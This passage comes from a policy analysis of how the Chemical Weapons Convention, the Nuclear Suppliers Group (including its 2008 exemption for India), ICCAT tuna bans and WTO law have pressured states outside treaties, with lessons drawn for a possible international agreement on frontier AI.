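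The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, but not only because of trade. A country that missed it would have had no seat on the OPCW's first executive council and no nationals among the organization's inspectors. The United States also had little to give up by joining, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985. The vote is good evidence that a trade ban can create a lobby for a treaty inside a major power and help a government that already wants to join. It is much weaker evidence that a ban would persuade a major power that wants to keep what the treaty forbids.

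### Taiwan

Taiwan has a large chemical industry and has said that it will observe the convention's aims, but it cannot join because only states may become parties, and most governments and the United Nations do not recognise Taiwan as one. American rules therefore treat it as a destination outside the convention. BIS exempts Taiwan and Israel from one licence requirement, for certain chemical technology, but the exemption does not cover Schedule 2 chemicals.

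The Montreal Protocol exempts non-parties that comply with its rules from its trade restrictions, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade has no such exemption, so Taiwan cannot regain access by complying. The ban cannot induce Taiwan to join because Taiwan is not allowed to, but it still harms Taiwanese companies and their foreign customers.

An AI agreement that banned chip trade with every non-party in both directions would cut its parties off from TSMC in Taiwan, their main supplier. The drafters would need either an exemption based on conduct or a form of membership open to Taiwan. The World Trade Organization used such a form in 2002, when it admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

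### States that joined later

The convention began with 87 parties, and 106 more had joined by 2025. Rautenbach and Kumar write that its trade measures promoted universal adherence, but they don't name a state that joined because of those measures. Russia, Iran and Pakistan all ratified before the end of 1997, more than two years before the Schedule 2 ban began, though they may have been anticipating it. They had also been waiting to see what the United States would do, and Russia, which had the largest stockpile, wanted foreign help with the cost of destroying it.

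The later a state joined, the harder it is to credit the ban on Schedule 2 trade for its decision. Libya joined in early 2004, weeks after promising the United States and Britain that it would give up its unconventional weapons, and it hoped to end American sanctions that covered far more than chemicals. Iraq joined in 2009, under a government that came to power after the 2003 invasion. Angola and Myanmar didn't join until 2015. They had tolerated the ban for fifteen years, so it probably did them very little harm.

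Diplomacy may explain more of these decisions to join than trade does. Under an action plan it has followed since 2003, the OPCW contacts governments outside the convention, invites them to meetings and offers help with the legal steps. For a small country with no chemical weapons, the main obstacle may have been that joining was not a priority.

### Syria's accession under threat

Syria allows a cleaner comparison because the trade rules stayed the same while the military pressure changed. By 2013 it had been under the Schedule 2 ban for thirteen years without joining the convention, and it had kept a chemical arsenal that it later declared at about 1,300 tonnes. On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead, and on 14 September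 Syria submitted its accession.

Syria joined the convention 24 days after the attack. Its chemical trade was no more at risk in September than in July, so the ban cannot explain the timing. Russia's part in the deal probably mattered too, since it offered President Bashar al-Assad a way to avoid the strikes and stay in power.

The threat was less effective at making Syria reveal everything it had. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's executive council set out how Syria was to eliminate its programme and asked for monthly progress reports. The OPCW was still issuing them more than twelve years later, including *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Assad's government had withheld information about the extent of the programme, and OPCW inspectors could investigate more freely only after the government fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW (2026), inspectors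 have visited 20 locations since March 2025 and collected about 6,000 documents, and the new authorities gave them more than 50,000 further pages in January 2026. Syria may have been required to declare at least two of the sites they visited in 2025.

### The four states still outside

Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the only states outside the convention in August 2025, according to OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). Three of them stay out for security reasons, which outweigh the chemical trade they lose.

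North Korea did not formally respond to the OPCW's attempts to make contact or to its invitations. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's chemical weapons stockpile at between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes, and the North Korean government presumably values these weapons as a deterrent. United Nations sanctions already block much of the country's trade, so the Schedule 2 ban has little additional effect.

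Egypt has long refused to join the Convention while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it would be giving up chemical weapons while its neighbour kept nuclear ones. Chemical exporters can offer nothing that would settle this. The issue is part of a wider negotiation over a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, for which the United Nations has convened a conference since 2019. The OPCW (2026) prepared a background paper for the conference's sixth session.

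Israel signed the convention on 13 January 1993 but has never ratified it. It has traditionally cited hostile neighbours' chemical weapons as the reason, and analysts add that it may fear inspections near its nuclear sites. Israel has the most developed chemical industry of the holdouts, so a trade ban should be most likely to work there. It keeps in touch with the OPCW, and six Israeli representatives registered as observers at the parties' 2024 conference. More than twenty-five years of the Schedule 2 ban have not led it to ratify, though it can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate and sell consumer goods freely.

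South Sudan became independent only in 2011, and nobody suspects it of having chemical weapons. It sends representatives to OPCW meetings, and its delay in joining seems due more to a shortage of administrative capacity than to a refusal. The ban has little effect on it because it has hardly any chemical industry.

For Egypt, Israel and North Korea, the disadvantages of joining appear to outweigh all the trade at stake. New members can no longer change that, since nearly every possible trading partner is already a party. The parties could increase the penalty for staying out only by adding more goods to the ban. The convention required them to consider further measures on Schedule 3 exports five years after it came into force, but they did not agree on a ban. Such a ban would have threatened supplies for ordinary industries in Egypt and Israel and closed a legitimate market to the parties'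 own exporters.

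## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that export nuclear goods, and it is not based on a treaty. Since 1992 its main condition of sale has been full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all the nuclear material in a country, not only the items supplied. In 2008 the members exempted India from this condition, although an Indian nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

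The group works alongside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return Article IV promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

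### How the group works

India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on stricter terms of sale. Exporters already had a forum, the Zangger Committee, but its task was to interpret the NPT's rule on exports, and France, a major seller, did not join the NPT until 1992. The new group was not tied to a treaty, so France could take part.

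The supplier governments write the group's guidelines, and the IAEA has published each version since 1978 as an information circular, INFCIRC/254. Part 1 covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment plants. These goods make up the "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. Part 2, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods, such as some machine tools and vacuum pumps, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a weapons programme.

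A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. For a trigger-list item, that government must obtain formal assurances from the buyer's government that nobody will use the item in a nuclear explosive, that guards and barriers will protect it, and that any later recipient will give the same assurances. The buyer also needs the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. If a government refuses to license a dual-use item, it notifies the other members, who must consult it before approving a similar sale. This discourages members from undercutting one another, but they can still approve the sale after consulting.

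The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat and no general budget, according to its latest account of itself, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Japan's mission in Vienna keeps the records, and the members meet once a year and decide by consensus. They do not vote on individual licences. The guidelines are not legally binding, so each member applies them through its own law. In the United States, this involves the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The buyer's obligations are firmer than the seller's because the buyer signs a binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

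### From safeguards on the item to safeguards on the country

The NPT bars its parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material involved. The Zangger Committee reads this narrowly for buyers outside the treaty. In its 2026 working paper, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), it asks for safeguards on the goods supplied and on nuclear material the buyer uses or produces with them. If a non-party bought a reactor on these terms, inspectors could track its fuel and plutonium, but the buyer could run a second, home-built reactor for weapons.

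The suppliers' 1978 guidelines left much the same gap, and the group was inactive from then until 1991. Inspections in Iraq after the Gulf War helped revive it. Iraq was an NPT party, but it had secretly bought dual-use goods and used them to build equipment that the trigger list would have controlled. In Warsaw in 1992, the members created the dual-use list and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new trigger-list exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. The guidelines count India, Pakistan and Israel as non-nuclear-weapon states because none had tested a nuclear device before 1967.

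The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) sets out two exceptions to the 1992 rule. A supplier may sell items essential for the safe operation of an existing plant if that plant is under safeguards. The rule also does not apply to agreements made before 3 April 1992 or, if a government adopted the guidelines later, before the date it adopted them. Russia and China later relied on these exceptions.

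Members added conditions over the next two decades. Since 1994 a supplier has had to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every formal condition. In 2004 members adopted a "catch-all" rule so that governments could stop the export of an unlisted item intended for a weapons programme. The next year they agreed on a procedure for suspending supplies to countries that break their safeguards agreements.

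The strictest conditions cover enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The 1978 guidelines asked suppliers for restraint and asked buyers of enrichment plants not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent, but they did not require buyers to belong to the NPT. Members agreed on stricter conditions in 2011, after negotiations that lasted almost a decade, according to *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012). Under these conditions, a buyer of this technology must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, have full-scope safeguards and effective export controls, and promise its supplier permanent safeguards.

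For enrichment plants, suppliers should also seek a binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and should as far as possible sell established technology in a form the buyer cannot copy. Buyers normally also need an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but the members accepted a regional inspection system as a temporary alternative. This suited Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other and had not signed the protocol. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment (2011) called the result a patchwork compromise between states worried about proliferation and states that also feared discrimination.

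| Year | Condition of supply | What a state with an uninspected nuclear plant could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Safeguards on the items supplied | Most trigger-list items |
| 1992 | Full-scope safeguards | No trigger-list items, except under old agreements or for safety |
| 2011 | NPT membership and other criteria for enrichment and reprocessing | None of this technology, even with an exemption from the 1992 rule |

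These are minimum conditions, and a supplier can demand more. In 2009, for example, the United States persuaded the United Arab Emirates to renounce enrichment and reprocessing in return for nuclear cooperation.

The members keep revising the lists. They made 54 changes after a review that ended in 2013, and in 2025 they amended the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it, to match their actual operating temperatures and to add helium. The IAEA published the latest versions of both parts on 21 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Members may adopt a change when the group announces it or wait for the IAEA's publication, which comes every three years, so one supplier country may control an item before another does. The enrichment rules have changed less. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) told that year's NPT conference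 that a review completed in 2024 had found no need to amend the arrangements for new enrichment technology.

### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were outside the NPT in the 1980s and had nuclear plants that the IAEA could not inspect. All three had accepted full-scope safeguards by the mid-1990s and then joined the suppliers' group, Argentina in 1994, South Africa in 1995 and Brazil in 1996. The timing suggests that supply conditions did not cause this change, since the group adopted its full-scope rule only in April 1992. South Africa had already joined the NPT in July 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had signed a full-scope agreement with the IAEA that December.

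Some suppliers had acted earlier on their own. Under a 1978 law, the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium to countries without full-scope safeguards, and Argentina began building a secret enrichment plant that same year. Brazil's armed forces started a secret programme about the same time, although West Germany had already agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel industry under safeguards. The refusal to supply them probably slowed both countries, but it also gave them a reason to develop the technology themselves.

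Military rule ended in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents wanted to reduce the armed forces' influence and end a costly rivalry. They visited each other's enrichment plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two governments set up a joint inspection agency. Suppliers seem to have influenced the last step. In 1990 West Germany, whose industry was involved in unfinished power stations in both countries, announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts and, within five years, for existing ones. By then Argentina and Brazil had much less to hide from inspectors and were still waiting for a great deal of foreign equipment.

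South Africa built six nuclear weapons despite losing its American fuel supply in the 1970s. President F. W. de Klerk later said he ordered them dismantled because the threat had receded after Cuban troops agreed to leave Angola, Namibia moved to independence and the Cold War ended. His government was also negotiating the end of apartheid, and some observers suspect that it did not want to leave the weapons to its successor. Better access to nuclear trade was one benefit of joining the NPT, but that benefit had been available for years while South Africa was building the bombs.

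In all three countries, the decision to stop came mainly from changes in government or security. Supply conditions had more influence on how a government then proved it had stopped, because an exporter could insist on inspection of the whole country rather than accept a promise.

### India, Pakistan and Israel

Suppliers had much less influence on the three states that kept their weapons. Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s and 1960s, before the group existed. Pakistan built enrichment centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, using designs taken from the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. India developed its own versions of a Canadian reactor. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in May 1998, six years after the full-scope rule took effect. The group called a special meeting that October, but its members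 were already withholding most of what they could.

The embargo hurt India's civilian programme. Its home-built reactors were mostly small, and India mined too little uranium to run them at full capacity. By 2008 they were producing only about half of what they could have. India therefore had a strong commercial reason to accept full-scope safeguards, but it refused because it would have had to give up its weapons.

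India could also often find another seller. The United States had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but stopped supplying their fuel after its 1978 law. France took over in the 1980s, which the guidelines then allowed because the plant was under safeguards. After France adopted the full-scope condition, China, which was not yet a member of the group, supplied fuel in 1995. Russia sent more in 2001, citing the safety exception, although nearly all the other members considered this a misuse. Russia also agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, relying on a 1988 agreement that predated the rule.

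### The Khan network

The group could do even less about sellers that were not governments. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that served the European enrichment firm Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He first bought parts abroad for Pakistan's programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings for a nuclear weapon.

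The network spread the work among several countries. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts, and traders in Dubai handled orders and shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group. The network also used engineers and companies in Switzerland, Germany and South Africa, which were members. Its managers could order components separately, under false descriptions of their use, so that each looked harmless to a licensing officer. In October 2003 the authorities stopped the ship *BBC China* on its way to Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February, and the president pardoned him.

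The Khan case shows how a supplier control becomes less effective when the knowledge needed to make a product gets out. The group's founders had worried about a few governments selling whole plants, but Khan needed only drawings, skilled machinists and countries with weak export laws. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to control exports that could help to spread weapons of mass destruction. The resolution binds countries that never agreed to the group's guidelines, which the group could not do itself. The group adopted its catch-all rule at its meeting that year.

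### What India promised in 2008

In July 2005 the United States and India announced that they would resume civilian nuclear cooperation. The American government wanted a closer partnership with India, partly as a counterweight to China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors. But India would not accept full-scope safeguards, so the United States needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India.

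The members based the exemption on seven commitments, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) describes as steps India had taken voluntarily:

- separating its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones in stages
- placing the civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards
- signing an Additional Protocol for those facilities
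- withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that do not have it
- running an effective national system of export controls
- following the group's guidelines and control lists
- continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests and working towards a treaty to end the production of material for weapons

India was already doing several of these things. It had declared the moratorium after its 1998 tests and passed a new export-control law in 2005. The deal mainly added inspections of more reactors. In *NSG Waiver for India* (2008), Srivastava, who favoured the deal, counted 14 of the country's 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. Six of these were foreign-built and would have been under safeguards anyway, so the deal added eight. The remaining eight reactors stayed outside safeguards, along with the weapons complex and the fast-breeder programme, which can produce plutonium.

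Srivastava expected all of India's future power reactors to be civilian, so that about 90 per cent of its facilities would eventually be under safeguards. If eight power reactors stay outside safeguards, India would need 80 in total for 90 per cent of them to be inspected, and it has about two dozen today. Even that share would not limit the weapons programme, which needs only a few uninspected plants.

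Imported fuel could also help the weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 350, leaving 50 for military use. If it imports 250 tonnes for the civilian reactors, it can use up to 300 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons without diverting any imported fuel. The waiver did not cap India's military production or make it choose between fuel for power stations and material for bombs. Outside estimates of India's arsenal rose from 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, though it might well have built these weapons without the waiver.

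### How the members reached consensus

An exemption needed the agreement of all 45 governments then in the group. A meeting in August 2008 ended without a decision. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, called the discussion "robust and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008) and looked forward to a revised draft. New Zealand was one of six openly critical governments, along with Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. They wanted the group to end trade automatically if India conducted another nuclear test, to exclude enrichment and reprocessing technology from the exemption, and to review India's conduct regularly.

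The members met again in Vienna on 4 September. Britain, France, Russia and Japan supported the American draft, and Srivastava reports that only seven countries were still holding out at the end of the first day. On the 5th Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, publicly repeated the commitments on testing and exports. The chief American negotiator said his statement gave the talks momentum. By the early hours of the 6th Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised text, and Austria and Ireland were still holding out.

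China had reportedly encouraged those two to resist, and it asked for a third round of talks. President George W. Bush then reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session, and after three hours the German chairman announced a consensus. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) condemned what it called strong-arm pressure by the United States on the six critics.

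Each of the 45 governments could in principle veto the decision, but doing so became harder as others gave way, because the last government to object would have taken all the blame from the United States, India and the companies hoping for contracts. None of the six critics was a major seller of reactors. China could have withstood the blame more easily, but it preferred to let smaller states object and did not block the decision alone.

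The critics got less than they had asked for on testing. The waiver does not directly mention a future Indian test, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported. Paragraph 16 of the guidelines does cover tests, and any member can call for consultations under it. But members decide by consensus whether to end cooperation, so a single supplier that wanted to keep selling could block a collective cut-off. Others could still stop their own sales, and the United States kept the right to do so in its bilateral agreement with India.

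The critics got more of what they wanted on enrichment and reprocessing. The waiver left such exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, and in 2011 the members rewrote those paragraphs to require NPT membership. The Hindu (2011) reported that the change would effectively nullify the 2008 waiver for this technology.

### What India gained

Suppliers can now sell India reactors, fuel and other listed goods for its inspected facilities, although it has not joined the NPT or accepted full-scope safeguards. India has benefited most from buying uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, France and Canada, which ended its inspected reactors' dependence on the country's small mines. Some sellers remained stricter than the group. Australia, which has some of the world's largest uranium reserves, signed a cooperation agreement with India in 2014 but did not agree to sell it uranium until July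 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026).

Reactors have been slower to arrive. In 2008 France hoped to build six in India and Russia four more. Russia began building additional units at Kudankulam, but no French or American reactor was under construction in India by 2025. The main obstacle was an Indian act of 2010 that exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident, a risk foreign manufacturers were unwilling to take. In December 2025 India replaced this act and its Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which had kept private companies out, as India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* explains. By August 2026 the government was planning to admit private and foreign investors, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

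Pakistan asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. It offered a smaller market, and the Khan affair had damaged its reputation as an exporter. The contrast suggests that the suppliers were responding to India's size and strategic value at least as much as to its conduct. The embargo had held back India's power industry for decades, but the suppliers eventually gave up their main demand in return for inspection of eight more reactors and promises about exports and testing.

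### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group on 27 May 2004. It had already built one power reactor for Pakistan at Chashma, in Punjab, and had just agreed to build another. The full-scope rule did not apply to either because both agreements came before China joined. Around 2010 the two countries moved ahead with a third and fourth reactor there. China argued that its earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered these. The United States objected that China had not mentioned them when it joined.

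The proposed sale was a main topic at the group's 2011 meeting, according to Arms Control Today. China never asked for an exemption like India's, and the other members did not stop the sale. The third and fourth reactors at Chashma began operating in 2016 and 2017. Two much larger ones followed near Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. All of them are under IAEA safeguards, so Pakistan has bought them on roughly the terms that applied before 1992.

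China's reading of the rule is hard to defend for the later reactors, because an exception for existing agreements would have no limit if a broad promise of cooperation could cover any reactor sold twenty years afterwards. But the group has no court to settle the question and cannot impose penalties, and it would need China's consent to decide against China. The exemption for India had also made it harder for the United States to insist on the rule. A similar group of chip suppliers would face the same difficulty if a large producer joined and then interpreted the rules for itself.

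### The dispute over India's membership

India now wants to join the group. The waiver commits India to follow the guidelines as they change, but India has no vote on amendments, although the chair consults it about them. The 2011 rules on enrichment showed how an amendment could put India at a disadvantage. As a member, India could block such changes and also Pakistan's admission.

President Barack Obama announced American support for Indian membership in November 2010, and the United States gave the group a discussion paper on the subject in 2011. The Arms Control Association noted that India would be the first member that did not belong to the NPT or a nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty. India formally declared its adherence to the guidelines on 9 May 2016, and Pakistan did the same nine days later.

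At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, said that NPT membership was one of the group's five criteria and that he hoped India would sign the treaty, according to Business Standard's *China doesn't budge, no NSG for India*. The group's published account is less rigid, listing five factors, "among others", that members should consider, so they could admit India by consensus without changing any rule. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News, named Switzerland and Austria as also reluctant and argued that the United States had less leverage than in 2008.

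China's position protects Pakistan's interests as well as the treaty. China has said that India and Pakistan must meet the same standard, which keeps India out as long as neither joins the NPT. Unlike in 2008, it has objected openly. India was still gathering support in June 2026. During a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi that month, Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The IAEA's May 2026 list still shows India, Pakistan and Israel as states that follow the guidelines without belonging to the group.

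### The complaint that the group is a cartel

Many developing countries object to the group itself. Article IV of the NPT recognises every party's right to develop peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. States that gave up nuclear weapons on those terms then faced extra conditions set by a group of suppliers to which most of them did not belong, which is why critics call it a cartel. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, returned to the subject before the 2026 NPT conference in *Неотъемлемое право развивать исследования, производство и использование ядерной энергии в мирных целях* (2025), a paper on the right to peaceful use.

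Parties to the treaty have taken up the complaint at its conferences. In 2000 they asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear development in states party to the treaty. The chair of the committee on safeguards repeated the point in 2022 and called for removing undue constraints on trade between parties, but the conference ended without an agreed text.

In the IAEA's 2026 circular, the suppliers acknowledge the concern about rules made without the states that must follow them. They reply that they have refused listed items to few NPT parties and that almost all refusals have concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. They do not limit total supply, as a commercial cartel would, and most members are themselves importers who must give the same assurances as any other importer. Rich countries also dominate the group less than they once did. Argentina,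 Brazil and South Africa have chaired it since 2022, and it held a special session for African governments in 2025.

This answers the complaint fairly well for reactors and fuel, since an NPT party with full-scope safeguards already meets the main condition and can usually buy. Refusal rates are a weaker defence, because a government that expects a refusal may never apply. The reply is also less convincing on enrichment and reprocessing. A handful of advanced countries do nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing, and rules that keep buyers from copying their technology protect those countries' business as well as everyone's security, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

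The critics also cite the exception for India. In 1995 the NPT's parties agreed that new nuclear supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil and South Africa had accepted both conditions by the time they joined the group, but India now buys reactors and uranium without having accepted either.

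## Whether a treaty may lawfully burden states that never joined

A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it, but its parties can often agree to treat that state worse than they treat one another. For years, nuclear exporters refused to sell uranium to India without claiming that the NPT bound India. Whether such treatment is lawful depends on what the parties do to the outside state and what they have already promised it, especially under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO).

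### The need for consent

Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. Lawyers call this rule *pacta tertiis*, after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties, and the Convention sets it out in Articles 34 to 38. Article 35 states that an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. A government that ignores an invitation to limit its data centres has therefore not accepted an obligation to do so. Rights are easier to create, because Article 36 lets the parties assume that an outside state agrees to a benefit unless it indicates otherwise.

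Article 37 protects a non-party that has accepted an obligation or a right under a treaty. The parties generally need its consent to change the obligation, and they cannot withdraw a right that they meant to be irrevocable.

Article 38 recognises that a treaty rule can also bind outsiders as customary law, which consists of general practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. Most governments think custom forbids the use of chemical weapons even by Egypt and Israel, which never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Limits on what a state may possess are much harder to establish this way. The International Court of Justice held in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, its 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua, that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. A limit on AI development would likewise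 initially bind only states that accepted it, and a state that objected consistently while a custom was forming could usually stay outside it.

The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did with Resolution 1540 on export controls. This is consistent with *pacta tertiis* because members accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to help against a major power or its close allies.

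### The Free Zones judgment

Treaties of 1815 and 1816 created customs-free zones around Geneva, in what is now France, so that the city could trade freely with the surrounding countryside. In Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles, the victors of the First World War declared these arrangements out of date and left France and Switzerland to agree on new ones. Switzerland, which was not a party to the treaty, accepted the article in a written note but said it did not agree to abolish the zones. Swiss voters rejected a replacement agreement in February 1923, and that November France moved its customs line to the border anyway.

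In *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles bound Switzerland, which was not a party, only as far as the Swiss note had accepted it. The zones therefore survived, and France had to pull back its customs posts. The court added that states can give a non-party an enforceable right by treaty, but only if they intended to create one and the non-party accepted it.

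France had put the customs posts on its own soil, where a state can normally collect duties as it likes. It lost because it had an earlier obligation to Switzerland, which a later treaty with other countries could not cancel. Parties to an AI agreement would face the same problem, since China, Russia and most other possible holdouts belong to the WTO and already have trade rights under it. The parties could waive their trade rights against one another, but not an outsider's rights.

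### Tuna from states outside the rules

Parties to a treaty can put an outsider at a disadvantage without claiming to bind it, provided they owe it no obligation that prevents them from doing so. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) did this in the 1990s. Its members had cut their catches of bluefin tuna, but boats registered in three non-members, Belize, Honduras and Panama, kept fishing. Observers saw boats from Belize and Honduras in the Mediterranean during the closed season, when the tuna were spawning, and import documents showed large exports. Belize did not answer ICCAT's letters, and Honduras replied but took no action.

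ICCAT could not order these governments to control their fleets, so it told its members to stop buying the fish. ICCAT (1996) recommended a ban, effective August 1997, on bluefin from Belize and Honduras. Panama had until January 1998 to change its practices. The United States joined the ban although it bought no bluefin from any of the three. A commenter called the American rule pointless for that reason. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species Fisheries; Import Restrictions* (1997) replied that the country had to close a potential market once Japan and others had closed theirs.

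All three governments eventually gave way:

- Panama joined ICCAT in December 1998 and cut its register to 85 licensed vessels. ICCAT (1999) lifted the ban although some Panamanian boats still seemed to be breaking the rules.
- Honduras sharply reduced its tuna fleet and joined in January 2001, according to ICCAT (2002).
- Belize struck many boats off its register, passed new fisheries laws and began monitoring its fleet. ICCAT agreed to end the bans on its bluefin, swordfish and bigeye tuna from January 2004 without making membership a condition.

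The bans depended on how the boats fished, not on whether their governments had signed a treaty. None of the three countries challenged the bans at the WTO, so no tribunal ruled on them. The countries were also easy targets because they had small economies and many of the boats on their registers belonged to foreigners. The owners could register elsewhere, and by 2000 ICCAT was also banning bigeye from Cambodia and from St Vincent and the Grenadines.

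ICCAT adopted general rules on trade measures in 2006 and can apply them to its own members. In September 2024 it sent Angola, a member, a warning letter under these rules that listed failures in reporting and implementation (ICCAT, 2024). An organisation that applies the same trade measures to members that breach its rules can more easily argue that it is not punishing other states for staying out.

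Under Article 8 of the UN's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, only states that join a regional fishing body, or agree to apply its rules, may have access to the fish it manages. This binds only the agreement's parties (93 in 2023), although the wording appears to cover all states. Other states keep whatever freedom to fish they have under the general law of the sea. Under Article 17, measures to deter boats that undermine the rules must be consistent with international law.

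The negotiators had a harder time with inspections. Countries with distant-water fleets argued that only a ship's own government, the flag state, could lawfully arrest it on the high seas, according to a United Nations (2024) guide to the agreement. Under the compromise, a member of a regional body may board a ship from a country outside that body if both countries are parties to the wider agreement. An AI agreement could similarly separate inspection from limits. A state that refused a cap on training runs might still accept a general duty to admit inspectors.

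### Four kinds of pressure

An agreement on frontier AI could put pressure on holdouts in several ways, which raise different legal problems.

| Measure | Main legal limits | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | WTO rules on exports; earlier commercial treaties | Strong in general law; arguable at the WTO |
| Banning imports | WTO rules against import bans and discrimination | Fairly strong if based on conduct |
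| Forbidding resale by another country's firms | Limits on a state's jurisdiction abroad | Doubtful without that country's consent |
| Disabling equipment or using force | Sovereignty, non-intervention and the UN Charter | Weak without consent, Security Council approval or an armed attack |

### Banning imports

The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), seems at first to rule out a ban on imports from non-parties. Article I requires each member to treat every other member's goods as well as it treats the same goods from anywhere else. Article XI forbids most import and export bans, and Article XIII requires any permitted restriction to apply equally to all members. A party to an environmental treaty appears to break all three if it accepts a refrigerator from one WTO member but refuses an identical one from another only because that member has not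 joined the treaty.

Article XX allows members to restrict trade where necessary to protect human life or health, or to conserve an exhaustible natural resource if they also restrict their own producers or consumers. They may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use the exception as a cover for protectionism. The OECD found in 1997 that nobody had challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. The points it listed in their defence included scientific assessments, broad international agreement and the exemption for non-parties that follow the controls.

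The Shrimp-Turtle dispute later tested this kind of argument. An American law banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their fishermen to protect sea turtles, usually by fitting nets with a trapdoor through which turtles could escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted that a country could condition market access on an exporter's conservation policy, but ruled against the way the United States had applied its law.

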